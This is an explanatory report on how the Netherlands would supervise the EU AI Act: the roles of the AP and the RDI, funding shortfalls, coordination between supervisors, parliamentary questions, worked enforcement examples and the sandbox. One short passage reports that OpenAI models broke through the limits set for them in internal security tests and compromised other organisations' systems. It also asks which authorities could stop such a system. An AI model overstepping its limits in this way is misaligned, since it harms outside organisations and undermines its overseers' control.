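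Fines are another point of friction, because one act, such as using sensitive data to train a hiring system, could breach both the GDPR and the AI Act. The AI Act requires an authority to take account of fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct. The AP should presumably take at least as much account of its own fines, so its two departments would have to coordinate their penalties while remaining independent of each other.

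The AP has two roles in preparing the bill. Like the other intended supervisors, it tests whether it can carry out its new tasks, and as the data protection authority it also gives formal advice on the legislation.

### Money and staff

The capacity objection is the best supported, and part of the evidence comes from the AP itself. In 2024, before it had any task under the AI Act, the AP handled more than 7,500 complaints and almost 40,000 data breach reports. But the *Jaarverslag 2024* acknowledges that complaints from the public went unhandled for too long, that companies waited a long time for decisions, and that the AP had too little capacity to supervise algorithms and AI.

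The AP's budget will fall to €56.8 million in 2027, Monterie reports, which is €3.1 million (about 5%) less than in 2026. The cut is €3.8 million smaller than the government had planned a year earlier, but larger cuts follow from 2028. By 2030 the budget would be €49.4 million, about 18% below the 2026 level before inflation. The AP says it needs €100 million. That amount is for the whole organisation, so the difference of about €43 million in 2027 is not the cost of supervising the AI Act.

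The AP's existing money for algorithms is not meant for supervision under the AI Act. *Scenario's algoritmetoezicht* (2022), Privacy Company's advisory report on the AP's coordinating role, puts the extra budget for that role at €1 million in 2023, rising to €3.6 million a year from 2026. According to the report, this money is separate from the budget for a future AI Act authority and from the budget for the AP's GDPR supervision of government algorithms.

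The AFM's experience suggests that early staffing estimates may be too low. The AFM had planned four full-time positions for the AI Act and concluded after a few trial investigations that this was not enough. The AP will clearly need many more people than the AFM, because its share of Annex III is much larger. The difference in staff will not be proportional, since some tasks, such as setting up an incident desk, take about as much work for a small field as for a large one. The AP may also have to search for the systems it supervises. According to MLex, the AP reported in March 2026 that organisations often wrongly label AI systems as ordinary algorithms.

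The AFM expects to absorb the extra staff within its current cost framework, and the financial sector pays for its supervision. The AP depends on the national budget, although Article 3.9 of the bill would let it charge companies for costs connected with the use of its powers. Those charges could pay for part of an investigation, but they are a less certain source of funding for permanent staff, because the AP must hire them before it can charge anyone.

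The bill has to wait for full funding, but the government's letter also mentions setting new priorities within existing budgets. Members of the left-wing party PRO said they trusted the AP to do the work well, but warned in their questions to the Tweede Kamer that without enough money it would have to choose between its tasks. They asked the government to promise that this would not happen. The right-wing party JA21 added that AI specialists are scarce, so money alone may not be enough.

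Choosing sector inspectorates instead would not remove these costs, for the reasons given in the joint advice. The shortage is therefore a stronger argument for funding the AP properly than for replacing it. Without that money, the separation inside the AP will help only a little, because the bill does not guarantee the AI Act department a budget or a minimum number of staff. The AP also cannot set aside its GDPR work, because EU law requires it to handle complaints. On the current figures, the larger cuts would begin in 2028, just after the high-risk rules for Annex III start to apply.

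## Who coordinates, and who decides when both are involved

The AP will share many of its cases with other supervisors, however much money it gets. If exam-marking software discriminates, for example, the AP, the education inspectorate and the national human rights institute may all have reason to act. The government wants the AP and the RDI to coordinate the supervisors jointly.

The joint advice proposed that the coordinators help supervisors share information and agree on what the rules mean, while each supervisor still makes its own decisions. The coordinators would not have the power to settle disputes, for instance by deciding who takes a case. The bill follows the advice on this point, but in June 2026 members of parliament asked questions that leaned towards giving the coordinators that power.

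### Coordination by agreement

In their first letter, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur wrote that coordination must not reduce any supervisor's final responsibility for its own tasks. In the third letter, they asked the government for a legal basis for one cooperation agreement among all the supervisors, with separate agreements between pairs of supervisors where needed. The main agreement would settle when supervisors inform each other about incidents and investigations, and what they do when several of them have powers over the same case. This should also spare companies duplicate requests for information. The supervisors could include their own procedure for handling disagreements.

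The letter illustrates the problem with a system for assessing pupils that nearly all Dutch secondary schools use. If the system breaks the AI Act's product rules and may discriminate, the market surveillance authority can order the maker to recall and repair it, and restrict its use in the meantime, which would suddenly leave schools without it. The two bodies concluded that the market surveillance authority and the education inspectorate should plan the measure together, so that teaching can continue while the harm stops. They did not explain what happens if the inspectorate wants to wait and the market surveillance authority does not. Under their model the AP would presumably decide, because it would hold the power under the AI Act.

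There is a good legal reason for leaving decisions where they are. EU law protects the AP from outside instructions when it enforces the GDPR, so the RDI, as part of a ministry, could not overrule it there. If the AP could overrule the RDI, the minister would have to answer to parliament for decisions the AP had made. The letter asked that the legal basis take account of such differences between supervisors.

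The model's weakness is that it depends on the supervisors' willingness to agree. If they disagree, a company may face two interpretations of the same rule until a court decides. Under the AI Act, if one member state objects to another's measure against an AI system, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified. The Act has no equivalent procedure for two supervisors in the same country. Dutch law could still specify which supervisor leads in a particular type of case, or set a deadline for objections, without letting either overrule the other.

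### The cooperation so far

The AP and the RDI have mostly spoken jointly. The AP's vice-chair and the RDI's inspector general both signed the third letter, and none of the three letters includes a separate opinion from either. The national working group that the RDI chairs also brought the supervisors together to share knowledge about how AI affects their work, according to the RDI's position paper.

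In the third letter, the two bodies announced that the supervisors would practise on example cases to work out how to cooperate. The two bodies also wanted to find out whether the existing forums were sufficient. These included the working group, the council of inspectorates and a platform for digital supervisors, and the two bodies did not want to add another that duplicated their work. They had earlier recommended that supervisors lend each other staff.

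This is good evidence that the two regulators can work together, but it comes from their work preparing advice. Neither has yet had to accept an AI Act decision by the other that it thought was wrong.

### Parliament's questions

In the written questions to the Tweede Kamer, the liberal party D66 asked which instruments the AP and the RDI would get to promote a uniform approach. It suggested joint enforcement frameworks, guidance on interpretation and shared supervision agendas, all of which would fit the model in the joint advice.

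The CDA asked how the government would keep ten authorities from interpreting and enforcing the rules differently, and how companies and citizens would know which one to approach. It was particularly concerned about cases where fundamental rights, product safety and sector rules overlap. PRO asked how the government would prevent supervisors from hesitating to act in such cases, and how often they would meet. The VVD, a conservative-liberal party, was not convinced by the reasons for spreading supervision across several authorities.

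JA21 went furthest, asking how the AP and the RDI could enforce coordination, how supervisors would resolve disputes, and which of them would ultimately lead when their powers overlap. It gave the example of an AI application that affects privacy, working relationships and health care at the same time.

The Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* is a version of the exchange with room for the government's answers, but the date of the reply is blank. The best guide to the government's position is therefore its April letter, in which the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat described coordination as a way to promote uniform interpretation, share good practice and make joint investigations possible. This answers part of D66's question but not JA21's, because the letter includes neither a way to settle disputes nor a general rule on who leads.

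During internal security tests, OpenAI models broke through the limits set for them and compromised other organisations' systems. In September 2026, Senator Nicolaï asked the government which Dutch and European bodies could investigate such a system and, if necessary, stop it immediately (*Vragen van het lid Nicolaï*, 2026).

The bill names no single body to take charge when a case involves several supervisors. The AP could investigate a leak of personal data, the RDI could act on the security of telecom networks, and the Commission supervises the underlying model. The supervisors' power to have online content removed would be of limited use, because Article 3.4 of the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* does not allow orders that lead to internet traffic being blocked or filtered.

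### What the bill adopts from the advice

The bill has a chapter on cooperation, data sharing and coordination. It adopts much of what the two bodies asked for, but often in more general terms.

| Request in the joint advice | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| A legal basis for one cooperation agreement among all supervisors | Article 5.1 requires an agreement between the market surveillance and notifying authorities. Article 5.3 requires agreements with fundamental rights authorities where necessary. |
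| Room for a procedure on disagreements | The supervisors may agree on one, but do not have to. |
| A broad legal basis for sharing information | Articles 5.1 to 5.3 allow sharing. For other supervisors, a ministerial regulation must first name the bodies involved. |
| A legal coordinating task for the AP and the RDI | Article 5.4 gives the task to the AP and the minister. |
| A joint secretariat for Dutch input to the EU's AI Board | None. Article 5.4 contains only a general task of contributing to consistent application in the EU. |
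| Shared expertise on general-purpose models | Article 5.4 covers expertise on AI in general. |
| The RDI takes on products that cross domains | Not adopted. |

The bill is stricter than the advice on one point. The two bodies asked for the option to make an agreement, but Article 5.1 requires the authorities to make one and publish it. However, the agreement only has to cover a uniform interpretation of the AI Act's terms.

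The obligation also does not apply to sector supervisors without a formal role under the AI Act, such as the education inspectorate. According to the joint advice, these supervisors most need a firm legal basis, since EU rules on market surveillance offer them little to rely on. In the example of the school system, the bill would therefore not require the AP and the education inspectorate to make an agreement. They could still make one, and the ministry expects such agreements.

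Member states use the AI Board to coordinate how they apply the AI Act. The AP and the RDI wanted a secretariat with a legal basis to prepare the Dutch contribution, partly to ensure that smaller or less involved supervisors had a say. The two can set one up under their general task, but without a specific provision the other supervisors have less assurance of being consulted.

The omission of general-purpose models matters less. The Commission supervises the models, but national authorities will often supervise the systems that companies build on them. The joint advice also noted that there are too many models for the AI Office to test them all, and that it has only limited authority over some open-source models. The AP and the RDI therefore proposed building expertise for all the supervisors, either jointly or by dividing the subjects between them. Article 5.4 allows this and also lets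 them develop technical infrastructure for the other supervisors.

### The minister as point of contact and coordinator

The AI Act requires one market surveillance authority to serve as the single point of contact for the Commission and the public. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat gives this task to the RDI, while Article 2.3 of the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* gives it to the Minister of Economic Affairs. The two are consistent because RDI officials exercise the minister's powers.

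The point of contact can refer a question to the right supervisor but gets no authority over how that supervisor answers. Referral is useful for a company that does not know which of the ten authorities to approach. It is more awkward when the question concerns the Ministry of Economic Affairs, because the national contact point is inside that ministry. Someone who suspects the ministry of using unlawful AI to select staff could also go directly to the AP.

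Some complaints will have to go to the AI Office in Brussels, such as a company's complaint about the provider of a general-purpose model it builds on. The joint advice recommended that the point of contact be able to forward such complaints, and that the ministries find out whether this needed a basis in Dutch law. The bill's articles on data sharing cover only exchanges between national bodies, so forwarding would have to rest on EU law or other Dutch rules.

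Naming the minister matters more for coordination. Under Article 5.4, the AP's formal partner is the minister, who could also issue rules on how the two build up and share expertise. The minister's policy rules for the AP under Article 6.2 could also cover this coordinating task, after the minister consults the Minister of Justice and Security. The minister could therefore set rules for the AP, its fellow coordinator, while the AP would have no comparable power over the minister.

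Where these rules apply, the minister could probably use them to influence how long the AP has to consult other supervisors, or when it has to involve them, but could not use them to decide a dispute about a particular company. This is the closest the bill comes to the stronger coordination that JA21 asked about, and it would give that power to a minister.

### Example: a facial recognition system

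Suppose a company sells a system that lets football stadiums recognise banned visitors. This is biometric identification, the only field in Annex III for which the Netherlands has to approve outside assessors. In the other fields, makers may assess their own high-risk systems. Biometric systems need an outside assessment if, for example, the maker has not fully applied the relevant European standards.

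The work would then proceed as follows:

1. RDI officials check, on behalf of the minister, whether an organisation that wants to assess biometric systems is competent and independent. If it is, they report it to the Commission and continue to monitor it.
2. The approved organisation assesses the company's system.
3. The AP supervises the system once it is on the market, and checks under the GDPR whether a stadium may process its visitors' faces at all.

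The RDI approves the assessor and not the system, so its approval does not prevent the AP from acting.

Cooperation becomes harder if the AP finds a serious defect in a system that has passed its assessment. The AP can order the maker to correct or withdraw the system, but only the RDI, acting for the minister, can take measures against the assessor. If the RDI thinks the assessor did its work properly, the two authorities may reach different conclusions about the same assessment. Both decisions could stand, because they concern different organisations. Article 5.1 would let the AP and the RDI share their findings, but it does not require them to agree.

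The arrangement is different for systems intended for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities. Article 2.1 of the bill excludes these systems from the minister's role. Under the AI Act, the market surveillance authority, which in the Netherlands would be the AP, carries out any outside assessment of them itself. The AP and the RDI therefore could not disagree over an assessment, but the AP would need to be able to test these systems and would later supervise the ones it had approved.

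In certain cases, a court or an independent administrative body must authorise biometric identification for law enforcement. The AP and the RDI also raised the question of how this authorisation relates to market surveillance, but their advice did not settle it. If a judge has permitted a particular use and the AP then restricts the system, the police would have permission to use a system that is no longer available to them.

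### Example: a connected doorbell

A wireless doorbell with a camera might use AI to tell people from animals. The RDI already checks whether such a device meets the rules for radio equipment. Since August 2025, these rules have also required many internet-connected devices to have safeguards for personal data and privacy. The AP checks whether the company handles the images in line with the GDPR.

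Both could therefore act without relying on the AI Act if strangers can easily view the video stream. The RDI would look at the device and could require the manufacturer to fix it or take it off the market. The AP would look at the processing and could act against the company that stores the images, which may not be the manufacturer.

The RDI would enforce the AI Act's high-risk rules for radio equipment, but those rules would probably not apply to this doorbell, because recognising animals is not a safety function.

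The AP could have a role under the AI Act even where the RDI has none. If the doorbell speaks to visitors through an AI assistant, the transparency duties apply, and the AP would supervise them. Facial recognition could make the doorbell a high-risk biometric system, which the AP would also supervise.

The bill does not fully cover information sharing in a case like this. Under Article 5.2, a supervisor may pass on what it learned in its AI Act work if a ministerial regulation names both bodies. If RDI inspectors found the unsecured video stream during an ordinary radio inspection, they would have to rely on other law to inform the AP's GDPR department.

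Both toy safety law and the radio equipment rules can apply to a connected toy. If the toy's AI is high-risk under both, the amended laws would make the NVWA responsible under toy safety law and the RDI responsible under the radio equipment rules. The joint advice was for the RDI to take up such a case in consultation with the NVWA. Under the bill, the two would have to agree on who acts first.

### The sandbox

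The regulatory sandbox would require the supervisors to cooperate before a product reaches the market. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat plans a single sandbox for all sectors, in which supervisors would give legal and technical advice but not data or computing facilities. The supervisors could not suspend any rules, so designating the whole country as a sandbox, which the VVD asked about, would achieve little.

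Under Article 4.1 of the bill, each market surveillance authority would advise on the systems it would later supervise. It could limit the number of applications it accepts in a given period. A limit would protect its other work, but a company's chances of being accepted may then depend on which authority it needs.

If several authorities are responsible for the same system, any of them could admit it to the sandbox but would have to inform the others. The joint advice had proposed a clearer arrangement, in which one authority would lead each project and all other supervisors would be invited by default to take part. It had also proposed that the AP and the RDI coordinate the sandbox as a whole. The bill leaves much of this to a ministerial regulation, which could also designate one authority to receive applications.

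Which supervisors take part in a sandbox affects which fines a company is protected from. A participant that follows the sandbox plan and the supervisors' guidance in good faith is not fined for breaking the AI Act. It is protected from fines under another law, such as the GDPR, only if the supervisor for that law was actively involved and gave guidance. For example, if the RDI advises a company whose AI manages an electricity network using data from individual households, the company would also need the AP's guidance to be protected from GDPR fines. The RDI could not handle such a project alone, because the AI Act requires the data protection authority to be involved when a sandbox project processes personal data.

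In April 2026 the sandbox was still a plan, although the AI Act then required member states to have one from August. The VVD asked whether the Netherlands would meet that date. The supervisors can already give general information about the AI Act, but they will get their formal tasks in the sandbox, under Article 4.1 of the bill, only when the bill becomes law.
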